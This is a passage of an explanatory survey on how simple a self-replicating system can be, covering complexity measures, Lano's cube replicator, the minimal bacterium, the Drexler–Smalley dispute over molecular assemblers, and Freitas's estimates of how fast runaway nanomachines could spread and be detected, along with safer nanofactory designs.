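Gitik solves a related problem in which the minimum is well defined. A space agency has a colony of machines that can jointly reproduce, wants to launch as little of it as possible, and needs to know which subset could rebuild the rest most cheaply. Gitik treats each subset as a point, draws an arrow wherever one subset can produce another, and searches for the cheapest route to the full colony. Twenty machines have about a million subsets, so the search is long but finite. The method works because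 the list of machines, the available resources and what can be made from what are all fixed in advance.

### The degree of self-replication

Chirikjian, a roboticist, doesn't look for a threshold. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, measures a degree of self-replication instead:

degree = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a supplied part

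If the supplied parts differ a lot, he suggests dividing by the most complicated one. A bacterium contains millions of amino acids, lipids and nucleotides, so it might score in the millions. He puts the self-replicating robots built so far in the tens or hundreds.

Suppose a robot builds its copies from 50 modules, each containing 100 pieces. Its degree is 5,000 ÷ 100, or 50. If a chip with a million components is added, the robot becomes far more complicated, but its degree falls to about 1, because almost all of the complexity is in the chip, which is supplied ready-made. That seems right, since the robot does very little of the work of making itself.

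The formula doesn't define "complexity". Chirikjian lists several possible measures, including the number of solid pieces, the energy or number of operations needed to make something, and the length of the computer program that controls its manufacture. These measures won't always agree, and even a simple count of parts can hide differences. In a count of a bacterium's amino acids, glycine counts the same as tryptophan, although tryptophan has far more atoms. The gap between millions and hundreds is wide enough to hold under most definitions, but a gap between 50 and 80 wouldn't be.

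He uses entropy to measure a different difficulty, the disorder of the supply. A robot that takes parts from marked trays has an easier job than one that picks them out of a heap. If a part can be in several arrangements with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A part in a known position has zero entropy, while a cube equally likely to be in any of its 24 orientations has about 4.6 bits. Symmetry helps because a plain cube looks the same in all 24, so the robot can't put it in the wrong way round. This entropy is a property of the supply rather than the robot, so the same robot can succeed with trays and fail with a heap.

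### The shortest description

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, say that modern theory can quantify von Neumann's threshold as the minimum description length of a self-reproducing automaton. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million zeros, so they are almost certainly much less complex than the results of a million coin tosses.

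Burks's objection applies to this measure too, although it looks like the one von Neumann lacked. Under a bare definition, a cell that is on is also a self-reproducing automaton, and one bit describes it. The minimum is therefore meaningless until someone decides what counts as reproducing. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program for an object, and the length of that program depends on the programming language. The difference between languages is negligible for an encyclopaedia but could easily exceed the 258 bits of Langton's loop.

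Doubrovinski first defines self-reproduction by what happens when someone alters part of the parent. A region is code if a change to it shows up in the offspring, and machinery if the offspring comes out as usual. A self-reproducer must have code that specifies its machinery, and that code must stop multiplying when the machinery is removed. The encyclopaedia pattern fails because it multiplies regardless. Burks's grid fails earlier, because it produces one growing patch rather than separate copies. The definition was designed to include von Neumann's machine, but whether the machine passes is still a conjecture.

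Doubrovinski then measures how much of the copying the object does itself. His first measure is the length of the shortest description, given the rules of the grid, of any machinery that could replace the parent's. If the rules copied any string of code touching one special cell, an object with a million cells of code would score almost nothing, because one cell of machinery would be enough. But this measure could make even von Neumann's constructor look simple, because a short program might describe the machinery as the result of trying every machine until one reproduces.

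Doubrovinski's second measure is the length of the shortest proof that some machinery will go on reproducing forever. Trial and error can't supply that proof, since a machine that has made a thousand copies may still fail on the next. The length depends on the system of logic used, and he offers only expectations about which kinds of object would score high or low. This is probably the most careful definition so far, but no one has used it to calculate a figure for von Neumann's machine.

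Zhang and colleagues apply the threshold to language models. Models that revise their own work often stop improving after a few rounds, and the researchers suspect that an equivalent of von Neumann's critical size explains this. They concede that there is no single scale of complexity for language models, so they define the threshold as the point at which a system can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of itself it is improving. They construct a program on paper that simulates its own source code, and argue that present models have only partial access to such a description of themselves.

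The comparison with a machine that carries its own description is reasonable, but it no longer involves the description's length, since a system could have a very long description and no access to it. Much of the paper's evidence for a plateau also comes from work published in 2023 and 2024. The paper points out that self-improving systems still rely on outside tests and criteria written by people, and treats this as a sign that they are below the threshold. In von Neumann's terms, those tests are supplied parts, and using them doesn't stop a system from improving.

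### Blocks and bacteria

*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) gives one of the few physical designs detailed enough for its parts to be counted. The replicator works in a fluid full of small cubes. Some cubes are inert filler and some dissolve after a while. Others glue their neighbours together, push things by expanding, or have ridges that help distinguish the kinds. A tape made of cubes holds the description. Sorters separate the incoming cubes by kind, and Recyclers load them onto carriers. A Decoder matches the carriers to the tape and releases the cubes in order, and a Builder glues them into layers. Two more machines, the Stick-Maker and the Copier, duplicate the tape.

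With eight kinds of cube, Lano needs seven Sorters, eight Recyclers and one of each of the other four machines, which makes 19 machines. At about 120 cubes each, they contain 2,280 cubes. He puts the tape at 72,960 cubes, 32 times as many as the machines. He seems to allow four eight-cube code words for each cube in the machines, since one each would take only 18,240 cubes. These totals are optimistic, because he thinks that using fewer than eight kinds is impossible and that using fewer than 16 would take some imaginative tricks.

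Adding kinds of cube makes this replicator bigger, because each kind needs its own Recycler and more sorting. For n kinds, the machines grow in proportion to n and the tape in proportion to n log n. Disorder also slows replication, because a Sorter recognises a marked cube in only one of its 24 orientations and so takes about 25 attempts on average.

The design is small because each cube can do so much. The pushing cubes keep time, the glue never fails, and there is no gravity, friction or rotation. Lano simulated the machines on a computer but only sketched the Recycler, and he says that the model is theoretical.

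The nearest biological equivalent is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016. They began with a *Mycoplasma*, which already had an unusually small genome, and removed genes it could do without. They ended up with 473 genes, and didn't know what 149 of them were for. The team kept some genes only because the cells grew too slowly without them, so a cell could stay alive with fewer.

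The cell also lives in a rich laboratory broth that supplies nearly all the small molecules it needs, including amino acids and fatty acids. In a poorer broth, it would need more genes to make the missing molecules. The same trade-off applies to the gut bacterium that can't make thymidine. When its engineers removed one gene from its description, they added thymidine to the supplies it needs.

The minimal cell's genome has 531,000 base pairs, which at two bits each come to just over a million bits. Lano's 2,280 cubes are of eight kinds, so they take three bits each, or 6,840 bits in total. The cell makes its own enzymes and membrane from small molecules, whereas Lano's machines receive working motors and glue, so the roughly 150-fold difference doesn't mean the cell is worse designed.

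If Lano's system is supplied with finished machines, five bits are enough to specify which of the 19 comes next, so the description shrinks from 6,840 bits to 95. The machines are no simpler, but the missing information is now in their maker's plans. If the supplier delivers the whole set assembled and ready to start, the description shrinks to a single bit, and Lano's system is in the same position as Burks's cell. If the system instead has to make its own cubes, its description must also cover the motors, the clocks and the glue.

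Burks listed nine kinds of part for von Neumann's kinematic model and observed that, conceptually, one could combine them all into a single element that performs every function. The minimum number of parts therefore depends on how much the supplied parts can already do, and so does every other figure here, from five cells to 473 genes. A figure for the minimum complexity of a replicator tells us very little without a list of what the replicator receives.

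## What did Drexler and Smalley disagree about?

Some bacteria can copy themselves from little more than sugar, salts and water. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed that engineers would eventually build machines that could do something similar. The central machine in the book is the molecular assembler, which works with reactive molecules (ones that readily form new bonds).

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and react wherever they happen to meet at a suitable angle. The chemist controls the ingredients and the temperature but not where the molecules meet. An assembler's arm would press a reactive molecule against one chosen spot on a workpiece, let it bond there and go back for another.

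Drexler thought assemblers could build almost any stable structure this way, including more assemblers. He used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading, which suggests something like von Neumann's universal constructor. But he later told the charity evaluator GiveWell that he had never claimed assemblers were universal in the strong sense that Turing's machine is. GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project reviewed the field in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015).

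### The arithmetic behind grey goo

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. Drexler assumed that it could place a million atoms a second. At that rate, it would need about 19 billion years to place the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon. So assemblers would first have to make more assemblers.

Freitas and Merkle reproduce Drexler's estimate of how long that would take. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer, and arrived at a total below 150 million for the whole replicator. To be safe he rounded this up to a billion. The copying time is then

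10⁹ atoms ÷ 10⁶ atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes, close to the time a bacterium needs under good conditions. If every copy starts copying too, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one replicator has become about 69 billion. The 12 grams of carbon that would have taken one assembler 19 billion years take the growing population less than 14 hours. On paper the replicators would outweigh the Earth within two days, though Drexler added that their bottle of chemicals would run dry long before.

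Drexler warned of a replicator that didn't need the bottle. Machines resembling bacteria, but tougher and able to feed on almost anything, might outcompete real bacteria and consume the living world. Artificial plants might crowd out real ones. Drexler used the name "gray goo" for this scenario, though he noted that the replicators need not be grey or gooey. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the scenario took up only two paragraphs and a footnote in the book, and an article in Omni magazine helped spread the phrase in 1986.

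This could happen only if such machines were possible and could get enough raw material and energy from their surroundings to spread. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether the machines were possible.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology. In September 2001 he wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American, that Drexler's robots would never arrive.

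Smalley started from the fact that the electrons holding two atoms together also respond to other atoms nearby, so adding one atom to a surface disturbs its neighbours. He estimated that an ordinary reaction involves five to 15 atoms. To control the reaction completely, he reasoned, an assembler would need a separate manipulator for each atom, and all the manipulators would have to reach into a region about one nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across.

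The fingers wouldn't fit, because they are made of atoms too. This is the fat fingers problem. Even in diamond, where atoms are packed very closely, a cube one nanometre on a side holds only about 176. If 15 fingers each had a tip of just ten atoms, the tips alone would take up 150 of those places and leave hardly any room for the reacting atoms, let alone for movement.

The sticky fingers problem, according to Smalley, is that an assembler would often be unable to release an atom in exactly the right place. A finger can lift an atom only by forming some kind of bond with it, and the atom will stay on the workpiece only if the workpiece holds it more strongly than the finger does. Smalley said that neither this problem nor the fat fingers problem could be avoided.

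Smalley had been less absolute four years earlier. Interviewed by Pescovitz for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he described the same two problems and estimated that 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, so 20 atoms give 60 separate motions to control. But he also said that with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it". In 1997, then, he thought bare fingers would fail but better tools might work.

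### Drexler's open letters

Drexler replied in an open letter of 16 April 2003, accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work and saying that nobody had proposed an assembler with a finger for every atom. His proposal, which went back to a 1981 paper, was to position whole reactive molecules. Their atoms don't need separate fingers because bonds already hold them in place, just as someone fitting a key into a lock controls the key's position and angle without holding each tooth.

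His example was the ribosome, which holds the end of a growing protein chain beside the next amino acid until a bond forms between them. It then moves along and repeats the step, adding amino acids in the order that the genetic instructions specify. Every atom of the finished protein has a definite place in the structure, although the ribosome never gripped the atoms one by one.

Freitas and Merkle develop this into an answer to both objections. Many reactions have only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it. They cite an experiment in which Ho and Lee did this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle is fine enough to move single molecules. Some tools would certainly stick to their load, but an engineer needs only a set of reactions in which the tool releases it, and the ribosome has such a set.

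The ribosome refutes Smalley's claim that the two problems are fundamental, but it is weaker support for what Drexler wanted to build. It makes one kind of bond, between about 20 kinds of building block, and produces flexible chains that fold up in water. Freitas and Merkle say it is unclear why other classes of product should be impossible. That is fair, but the ribosome doesn't show whether a stiff material such as diamond is one of the possible products.

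In 1998, Walch and Merkle calculated how a tool could place a carbon atom on a diamond surface and then let go of it. The carbon is attached to the tool's tip by a double bond. The tool pushes the carbon into a pair of atoms on the surface, and the carbon bonds to both. The tool then turns 90 degrees, which breaks the pi bond, one of the double bond's two components, and leaves a single bond between the tool and the carbon. When the tool pulls away, that bond breaks too, and the carbon stays on the surface. The twist is a way to make a sticky finger release its atom, but at the time it had only been modeled on a computer.

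Smalley promised a reply within a few weeks. After more than two months, Drexler wrote again in *Toward closure* (2003), listing three of Smalley's public statements. In 1999 Smalley had told the US Senate that people would learn to build things one atom at a time. His 2001 article said that putting every atom in its place would require magic fingers, but in March 2003 he again described the ultimate nanotechnology as building one atom at a time. Drexler took this to mean that Smalley had given up his objection, but someone can believe that chemistry will deliver atomic precision while doubting that robot arms will. Drexler was more convincing when he distinguished controlling where each atom ends up from grabbing each atom on the way, which the 2001 article had treated as the same thing.

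### Enzymes and water

On 1 December 2003, *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced Drexler's April letter and three new ones in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News. Smalley began by apologising for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had started his own interest in the subject. He welcomed what he took to be Drexler's agreement that machines with a finger for every atom were impossible. He thought the same argument ruled out placing larger building blocks, because a molecule brings more atoms to the reaction and so would require even more fingers. His argument still assumed that every atom needs its own finger, which Drexler had already rejected.

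Smalley then made a stronger argument, about enzymes. He agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it worked like an enzyme or a ribosome, but he asked where it would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. Enzymes also work in water, he wrote, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make an enormous variety of products, but no steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals, so an assembler limited to their chemistry couldn't make a laser or a computer memory.

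Water carries molecules around a cell and helps proteins fold into the shapes they need to work. The parts of a protein that repel water turn inwards, and the parts that attract it face outwards. Water also surrounds charged particles and forms weak bonds with many molecules. Smalley asked Drexler what would do these jobs in a dry machine. He argued that a machine that used water would have many limitations and vulnerabilities, and that a dry one would depend on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

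Drexler chose the dry machine, which by then he was describing as a nanofactory, a desktop-sized system with conveyors and positioning devices of many sizes that would assemble small parts into larger ones. It would contain no enzymes or free-roaming replicators. Computers would control it, and spare components would take over from broken ones. He thought Smalley's questions about damage and errors were systems engineering problems that ordinary factories already solve.

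Drexler relied on positioning molecules, rather than on a solvent, to control reactions. Suppose a workpiece has a thousand identical sites where a molecule could attach. In a liquid, the molecule could attach to any of them, but a machine can hold it against site 412 and keep it away from the other 999. That prevents most unwanted reactions. Atoms vibrate more than a trillion times a second, so holding the molecule there for a millionth of a second would allow at least a million collisions at the right angle, each a chance to react. Other chemical groups attached near the site could have effects like those of a solvent or a catalyst. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would choose a different reaction or a different thing to build.

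Smalley focused on that last sentence in his closing letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Reacting atoms have to pass through a particular sequence of arrangements, and a robot arm that can move and turn in a few directions doesn't control most of that path. He suspected that the reactions and products that would reliably work made up "a very, very short list". He thought a machine would need something very much like an enzyme at its tip to control the rest, and that the enzyme would need a liquid around it.

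The best question in the exchange was how long that list is, and neither Drexler nor Smalley could answer it. Reliability matters as much as variety. If a machine placed a billion atoms one at a time and made one error per million placements, each copy would contain about a thousand errors. Drexler expected that, with suitable reactants, chemical steps would be as reliable as switching operations in a computer. He based this on the analysis in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, but no experiment had tested it on a long sequence of steps.

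The evidence counts against Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a reply from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reports that A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov showed in 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water. Some even act on vapours, with no liquid. In June 2004 Drexler wrote to the magazine that he had heard of scientists who supported Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse his claim about water (Foresight Institute, *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, 2004). The Foresight Institute had an obvious stake in the dispute, but the enzyme results are ordinary published chemistry. However, they don't show that an enzyme can make silicon or steel, and the enzymes in those experiments came from living cells.

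### What grey goo had to do with it

Smalley ended his last letter by describing a talk to about 700 school students near Houston. They had written essays beforehand, and he read the best 30. Nearly half of these writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Baum adds that Smalley thought talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read warning in Wired in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002.

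Drexler argued instead that the potential for abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to do the research themselves, and that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually bring a backlash. He compared failing to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament. Both men had political reasons to care whether the technology was possible, which may be why the letters became so bitter, but those reasons don't affect the chemical question of whether a carbon atom will come off a tool.

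They were also partly arguing about different machines. Smalley kept returning to the tiny self-copying robot that had been prominent in *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler was defending a desktop factory. That factory would still be a replicator, since he expected one nanofactory to build another, but it would stay in one place and depend on people for molecules and power.

Neither man argued that an assembler must exceed a threshold of complexity to copy itself. Smalley argued that its tools couldn't do the chemistry, which would be just as true of an assembler with a trillion parts. Drexler allowed for a billion atoms to estimate how long copying would take, and he didn't claim that a smaller machine would fail.

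### Later assessments

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering sided with Smalley. They wrote that most scientists thought a mechanical self-replicating nanorobot was impossible, and repeated both finger objections. They added that collisions with surrounding molecules would keep knocking an assembler's arm off target, and that the chemist George Whitesides doubted an assembler could manage the energy its reactions would absorb and release. GiveWell points out that this discussion took up only parts of two pages, cited very few sources and seemed to be about the older idea of assemblers, so it may not apply to nanofactories.

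The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), written at the request of the US Congress, was more careful. Its committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems could not "be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which flatters Drexler a little because rockets did later reach space. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

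Some of the most useful judgements came from physicists who doubted Drexler's programme but didn't think Smalley had refuted it. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, on his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones called himself a sceptic but concluded that the exchange had not refuted Drexler as decisively as other sceptics had hoped. Philip Moriarty, who moves atoms with scanning microscopes, said in an interview reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of the proposal. But Moriarty saw no reason to think that methods designed for one material would work for practically all the others. This is close to Smalley's point about the short list, but it doesn't rely on his argument about fingers.

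Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for Drexler's proposal, was feasible even in principle. GiveWell describes the review as a shallow overview based mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Jones and Moriarty. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, had worked with Drexler. The interviewees generally found some form of the technology plausible, and none suggested that the 2003 exchange had settled the matter. Drexler and his collaborator Chris Phoenix thought a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer.

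Drexler told the reviewers that grey goo could arise only through deliberate design. He and Phoenix still considered runaway replicators physically possible, and Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make them eventually. But both expected other dangers to arrive first, such as cheap mass production of weapons. The reviewers remained highly uncertain whether grey goo was feasible.

### What laboratories have built

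Experimenters have since done, separately, several of the things that Drexler and Smalley argued about. In 2003 researchers at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, using mechanical force alone. This showed that a tip can release an atom it has picked up, at least with silicon at very low temperature. In 2019 a team from IBM and Oxford made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by using a microscope tip to remove unwanted groups of atoms from a larger molecule. Both experiments controlled chemistry at a chosen site with one tip rather than many "fingers", but each involved a few atoms and a great deal of human attention.

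Chemists at the University of Manchester built something closer to a ribosome in 2013. Their machine is a ring that travels along a molecular thread, collects three amino acids in order and joins them. It is far slower than a ribosome, and it strips the amino acids from the thread as it goes, so the instructions can be used only once.

Replication has gone furthest with DNA. In 2017 a group at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that act as templates for more pairs of rafts. The population doubled with each cycle of temperature and ultraviolet light, and reached about seven million copies in 24 cycles. The researchers supplied the rafts ready-made and ran the lamp, so growth would stop if they stopped doing either.

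As of late 2026, no laboratory is known to have built a molecular assembler that can make a working part of itself. Nor has anyone shown the long, reliable sequence of varied reactions that would answer Smalley's last question. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* reports that when an interviewer asked Jones how much progress researchers had made on the problems he had once set for Drexler's approach, he replied "Not a great deal". He said that some early progress with design software seemed to have stopped around 2008. Slow progress is some evidence that the chemistry is hard, but weak evidence that it is impossible, because so few people have worked on the problem.

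### How far Smalley's argument reaches

If Smalley was right on every point, nobody could build a dry mechanical assembler, so a plague of them would be impossible. Replicators that work in water would still be possible, since bacteria are an example and Smalley claimed only that artificial ones would have limits and weaknesses.

Even if Smalley's objections were correct, they would not apply to self-replicating robots or factories. They start from the difficulty of guiding atoms inside a reaction site one nanometre across. A steelworks heats ore and carbon by the tonne, and the reactions proceed without anything guiding individual atoms. A lathe removes a vast number of atoms with each shaving. Even a chip plant, whose products have features a few nanometres thick, makes them with light, gases and acids that act on a whole wafer at once. Freitas and Merkle also say that Smalley's objections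 apply to building with positioned molecules and not to self-replication.

Proving Drexler right wouldn't settle what large machines can do either. *Nanosystems* proposes factories that could double their own capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), using simple molecules made of common elements. Even if nanofactories could do this, it wouldn't follow that a robot industry that mines copper and buys chips could grow as fast or be as independent of suppliers.

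## What limits and safeguards were proposed against runaway nanomachines?

If Smalley was wrong and someone could build a nanomachine that copied itself from leaves and soil, making each kilogram of copies would take energy, most of which would end up as heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast such machines could consume the living world, a process he called global ecophagy, before the heat revealed or stopped them.

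At about the same time, Drexler and others were writing design rules meant to keep replicators from spreading at all. Unlike physical limits, these rules work only if builders follow them.

### How fast could they spread?

Freitas began with the simplest machine he thought could do the job. It has two molecular arms, a small computer and about 70 million atoms in all, and it could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. If every new component starts work as soon as it is finished, the mass of the population after t seconds is

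M = M₀ × e^(t/100)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Roughly 23 percent of that is carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines made mostly of diamond-like material. With nothing to slow it down, one machine would grow to that total in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Distance would slow the spread of nanomachines that leaked from a laboratory. Machines this small can't fly much faster than the wind, about 10 metres a second, so a population starting from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth. But if an attacker used aircraft to release them at a million evenly spaced sites, each group would have to cover only about 20 kilometres, which would take 40 minutes.

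Shortages of some elements might also slow copying. The published designs for nanomachine parts contain much more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and Freitas estimated that collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. He expected shortages of nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine to be easier to design around. Apart from these shortages, living matter would be an excellent raw material, because it supplies both carbon and fuel. Ordinary rock has about 1/700 as much carbon per kilogram and almost no usable energy.

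### The heat limit

Freitas thought waste heat was a tighter limit than distance or materials. Using a figure from Drexler's *Nanosystems*, he assumed that building a kilogram of nanomachines would release about 100 megajoules, compared with about 19 from burning a kilogram of wood.

The hottest step is the last doubling, when the machines have already converted half of the living world and consume the other half in one round of copying. If they work too fast, they cook their own food. The shortest time the last doubling can take without pushing the Earth's mean surface temperature above T is

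t = E ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here E is the heat the last doubling releases, in joules, and T is in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates into space at temperature T, the second is the power it absorbs from the Sun, and the difference is the power the machines can add. With sunlight alone, the formula gives a mean temperature of 8°C, lower than the real one because Freitas left out greenhouse gases. At 12°C, the Earth could radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs from the Sun. Freitas's value for E is 5 × 10²³ joules, so the last doubling would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months.

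| Mean surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The faster runaway nanomachines consume the biosphere, the more they heat the Earth, so they could avoid notice only by working slowly. Freitas estimated that the smallest warming climate measurements would detect immediately is about 4°C. He concluded that ecophagy at the pace that causes this much warming would take about 20 months, long enough to mount a defence.

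However, Freitas's value for E looks about ten times too high. It comes to 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of that matter could become machines and only half of the living matter is left for the last doubling. He estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, so half of it could release only 5 × 10²² joules. The formula already counts the heat from any sunlight the machines use. With the lower figure, the last doubling at 12°C takes about two months instead of 19. That is still much longer than two hours, but it leaves far less time to invent a defence after the alarm.

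The energy needed per kilogram is even less certain. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory if nearly every step were reversible, and the right-hand column shows how little protection the heat limit would then give. Freitas replied that nobody had a design anywhere near that efficient. Even after eons of evolution, plants take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. A machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably be inefficient, at least at first.

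The heat limit also would not delay the early stages of growth. By Freitas's figures, machines that copy every 100 seconds would weigh 50 million tonnes in under two hours. That is only 0.001 percent of the mass of living things, but from then on they would have to slow down to keep the mean temperature at 27°C, and the remaining 17 doublings would take seven months. Nothing would force badly designed machines to slow down. They might burn or boil whatever was around them, and so could ruin the biosphere sooner than Freitas calculated they could eat it.

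Much slower machines would escape thermal detection. But living things grow back, and Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. An infestation that slow would last for years, and people could find it by taking samples.

### Ocean, air and rock

Replicators might also multiply somewhere other than in living matter and attack it later. Freitas worked through three such cases.

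"Grey plankton" would grow on the seabed, where methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas calculated that instruments could detect them when they weighed only 20,000 tonnes, because their heat would warm the bottom 100 metres of water by 1°C. This seems much too optimistic, because the calculation treats the water as still. The replicators would add 0.005 watts per square metre, a tenth of the 0.05 watts that Freitas gives for the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior. In still water, that natural flow would produce a difference of 10°C over the same 100 metres. The real ocean has nothing like it because moving water carries the heat away, and it would carry away the replicators' heat too. Freitas also suggested counting the particles in seabed samples, which avoids this problem, though the counters would have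 to distinguish the machines from similar numbers of natural cells.

"Grey dust" would float in the air and build copies of itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen, using sunlight for energy. Ultraviolet light would destroy the smallest machines, so Freitas added a graphite shield to his design, which brought each machine's radius to 275 nanometres and its copying time to about 46 minutes. Starting from a single machine and ignoring the time it takes to spread, the dust would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Growth would then stop being exponential because the machines would shade one another, an effect Freitas called the opacity brake.

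Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust at 1 percent of full cover, about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Freitas hoped that dust monitors like those in chip factories could detect it at less than a hundred-millionth of full cover. By his growth formula, even that would give only about 14 hours' warning. His remedy, which would work only if it was ready in advance, was a fleet of defensive nanorobots carrying a fine net. Launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, the fleet would sweep the whole atmosphere in a day.

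The nanomachines called "grey lichen" would grow on bare rock and be made of silicon, aluminium, iron and other common elements. The supply of sunlight would severely limit their growth. Even if they covered all the land on Earth and captured 30 percent of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would need 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. Freitas thought regular sampling of soil and rock would almost certainly find them before then.

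### An attacker who plans ahead

The hardest case in the paper is an attacker who wants to destroy living things rather than convert them into more machines. The attacker's machines would multiply quietly until there were enough, then stop copying and start killing. Freitas thought defenders with equally good technology would have three advantages during the first phase. They could build their own machines beforehand, those machines would not need to spend effort on copying or hiding, and breaking a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the killing started, only the first advantage would fully remain.

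He also calculated the mass of defenders needed to stop a population of replicators from growing. If a defender needs time d to find and disable one replicator, and a replicator needs time τ to copy itself, the defenders' total mass must be at least d/τ times the replicators' total mass. For example, if replicators copy themselves every 1,000 seconds and a defender needs 100 seconds to find and disable each one, a tonne of defenders can hold ten tonnes of replicators steady. Because d includes the search, the required ratio is much higher if the replicators are well hidden or thinly scattered.

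Freitas considered looking for hidden nanomachines by sending monitoring machines into every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. He estimated that this would take some 10²¹ machines, which together would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy thought a defensive shield against ecophagy looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Joy had a point, because a fault or a hijacking in machines that already visit every cell could do the harm they were meant to prevent.

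Freitas made three recommendations:

- an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life as hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and replicate on their own, with exceptions for biology and for software simulations;
- continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite, to find and investigate unexplained hot spots;
- a long-term research programme on defences, including ways to tell hostile machines from friendly ones.

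His optimism depends on the last two. He concluded that early detection seemed possible in every case he examined, but only if people were already watching, and he assumed they would have defences ready. He also thought ecophagic machines would be so hard to design that they were very unlikely to arise by accident.

### Growing a factory without free-living machines

The assemblers Drexler described in 1986 caused worry because they resembled bacteria. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody needed to build such machines. Drexler summarized the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), writing that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He complained that talk of grey goo had distracted from serious issues, including strategic competition.

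The alternative is the desktop nanofactory that Drexler had defended against Smalley. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, describe one about the size of a microwave oven. Inside it, huge numbers of tiny fabricators, all fixed in place, join prepared chemicals into small blocks. Larger devices join those into bigger blocks until the product, which can be another nanofactory, is complete. This process is called convergent assembly.

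Productive capacity can therefore grow exponentially even though no fabricator copies itself. Phoenix and Treder thought a factory might build its duplicate in an hour. At that rate, one factory would become nearly 17 million in a day, if people kept supplying chemicals, power and space. If each factory weighed 10 kilograms, the final doubling would use about 84,000 tonnes of purified chemicals. A supplier would notice an order of that size and could refuse it.

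Freitas and Merkle describe a simpler scheme called exponential assembly, in which small robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms. Starting from one arm, the number doubles repeatedly until the surfaces are full. Parts, power and control signals all come from outside.

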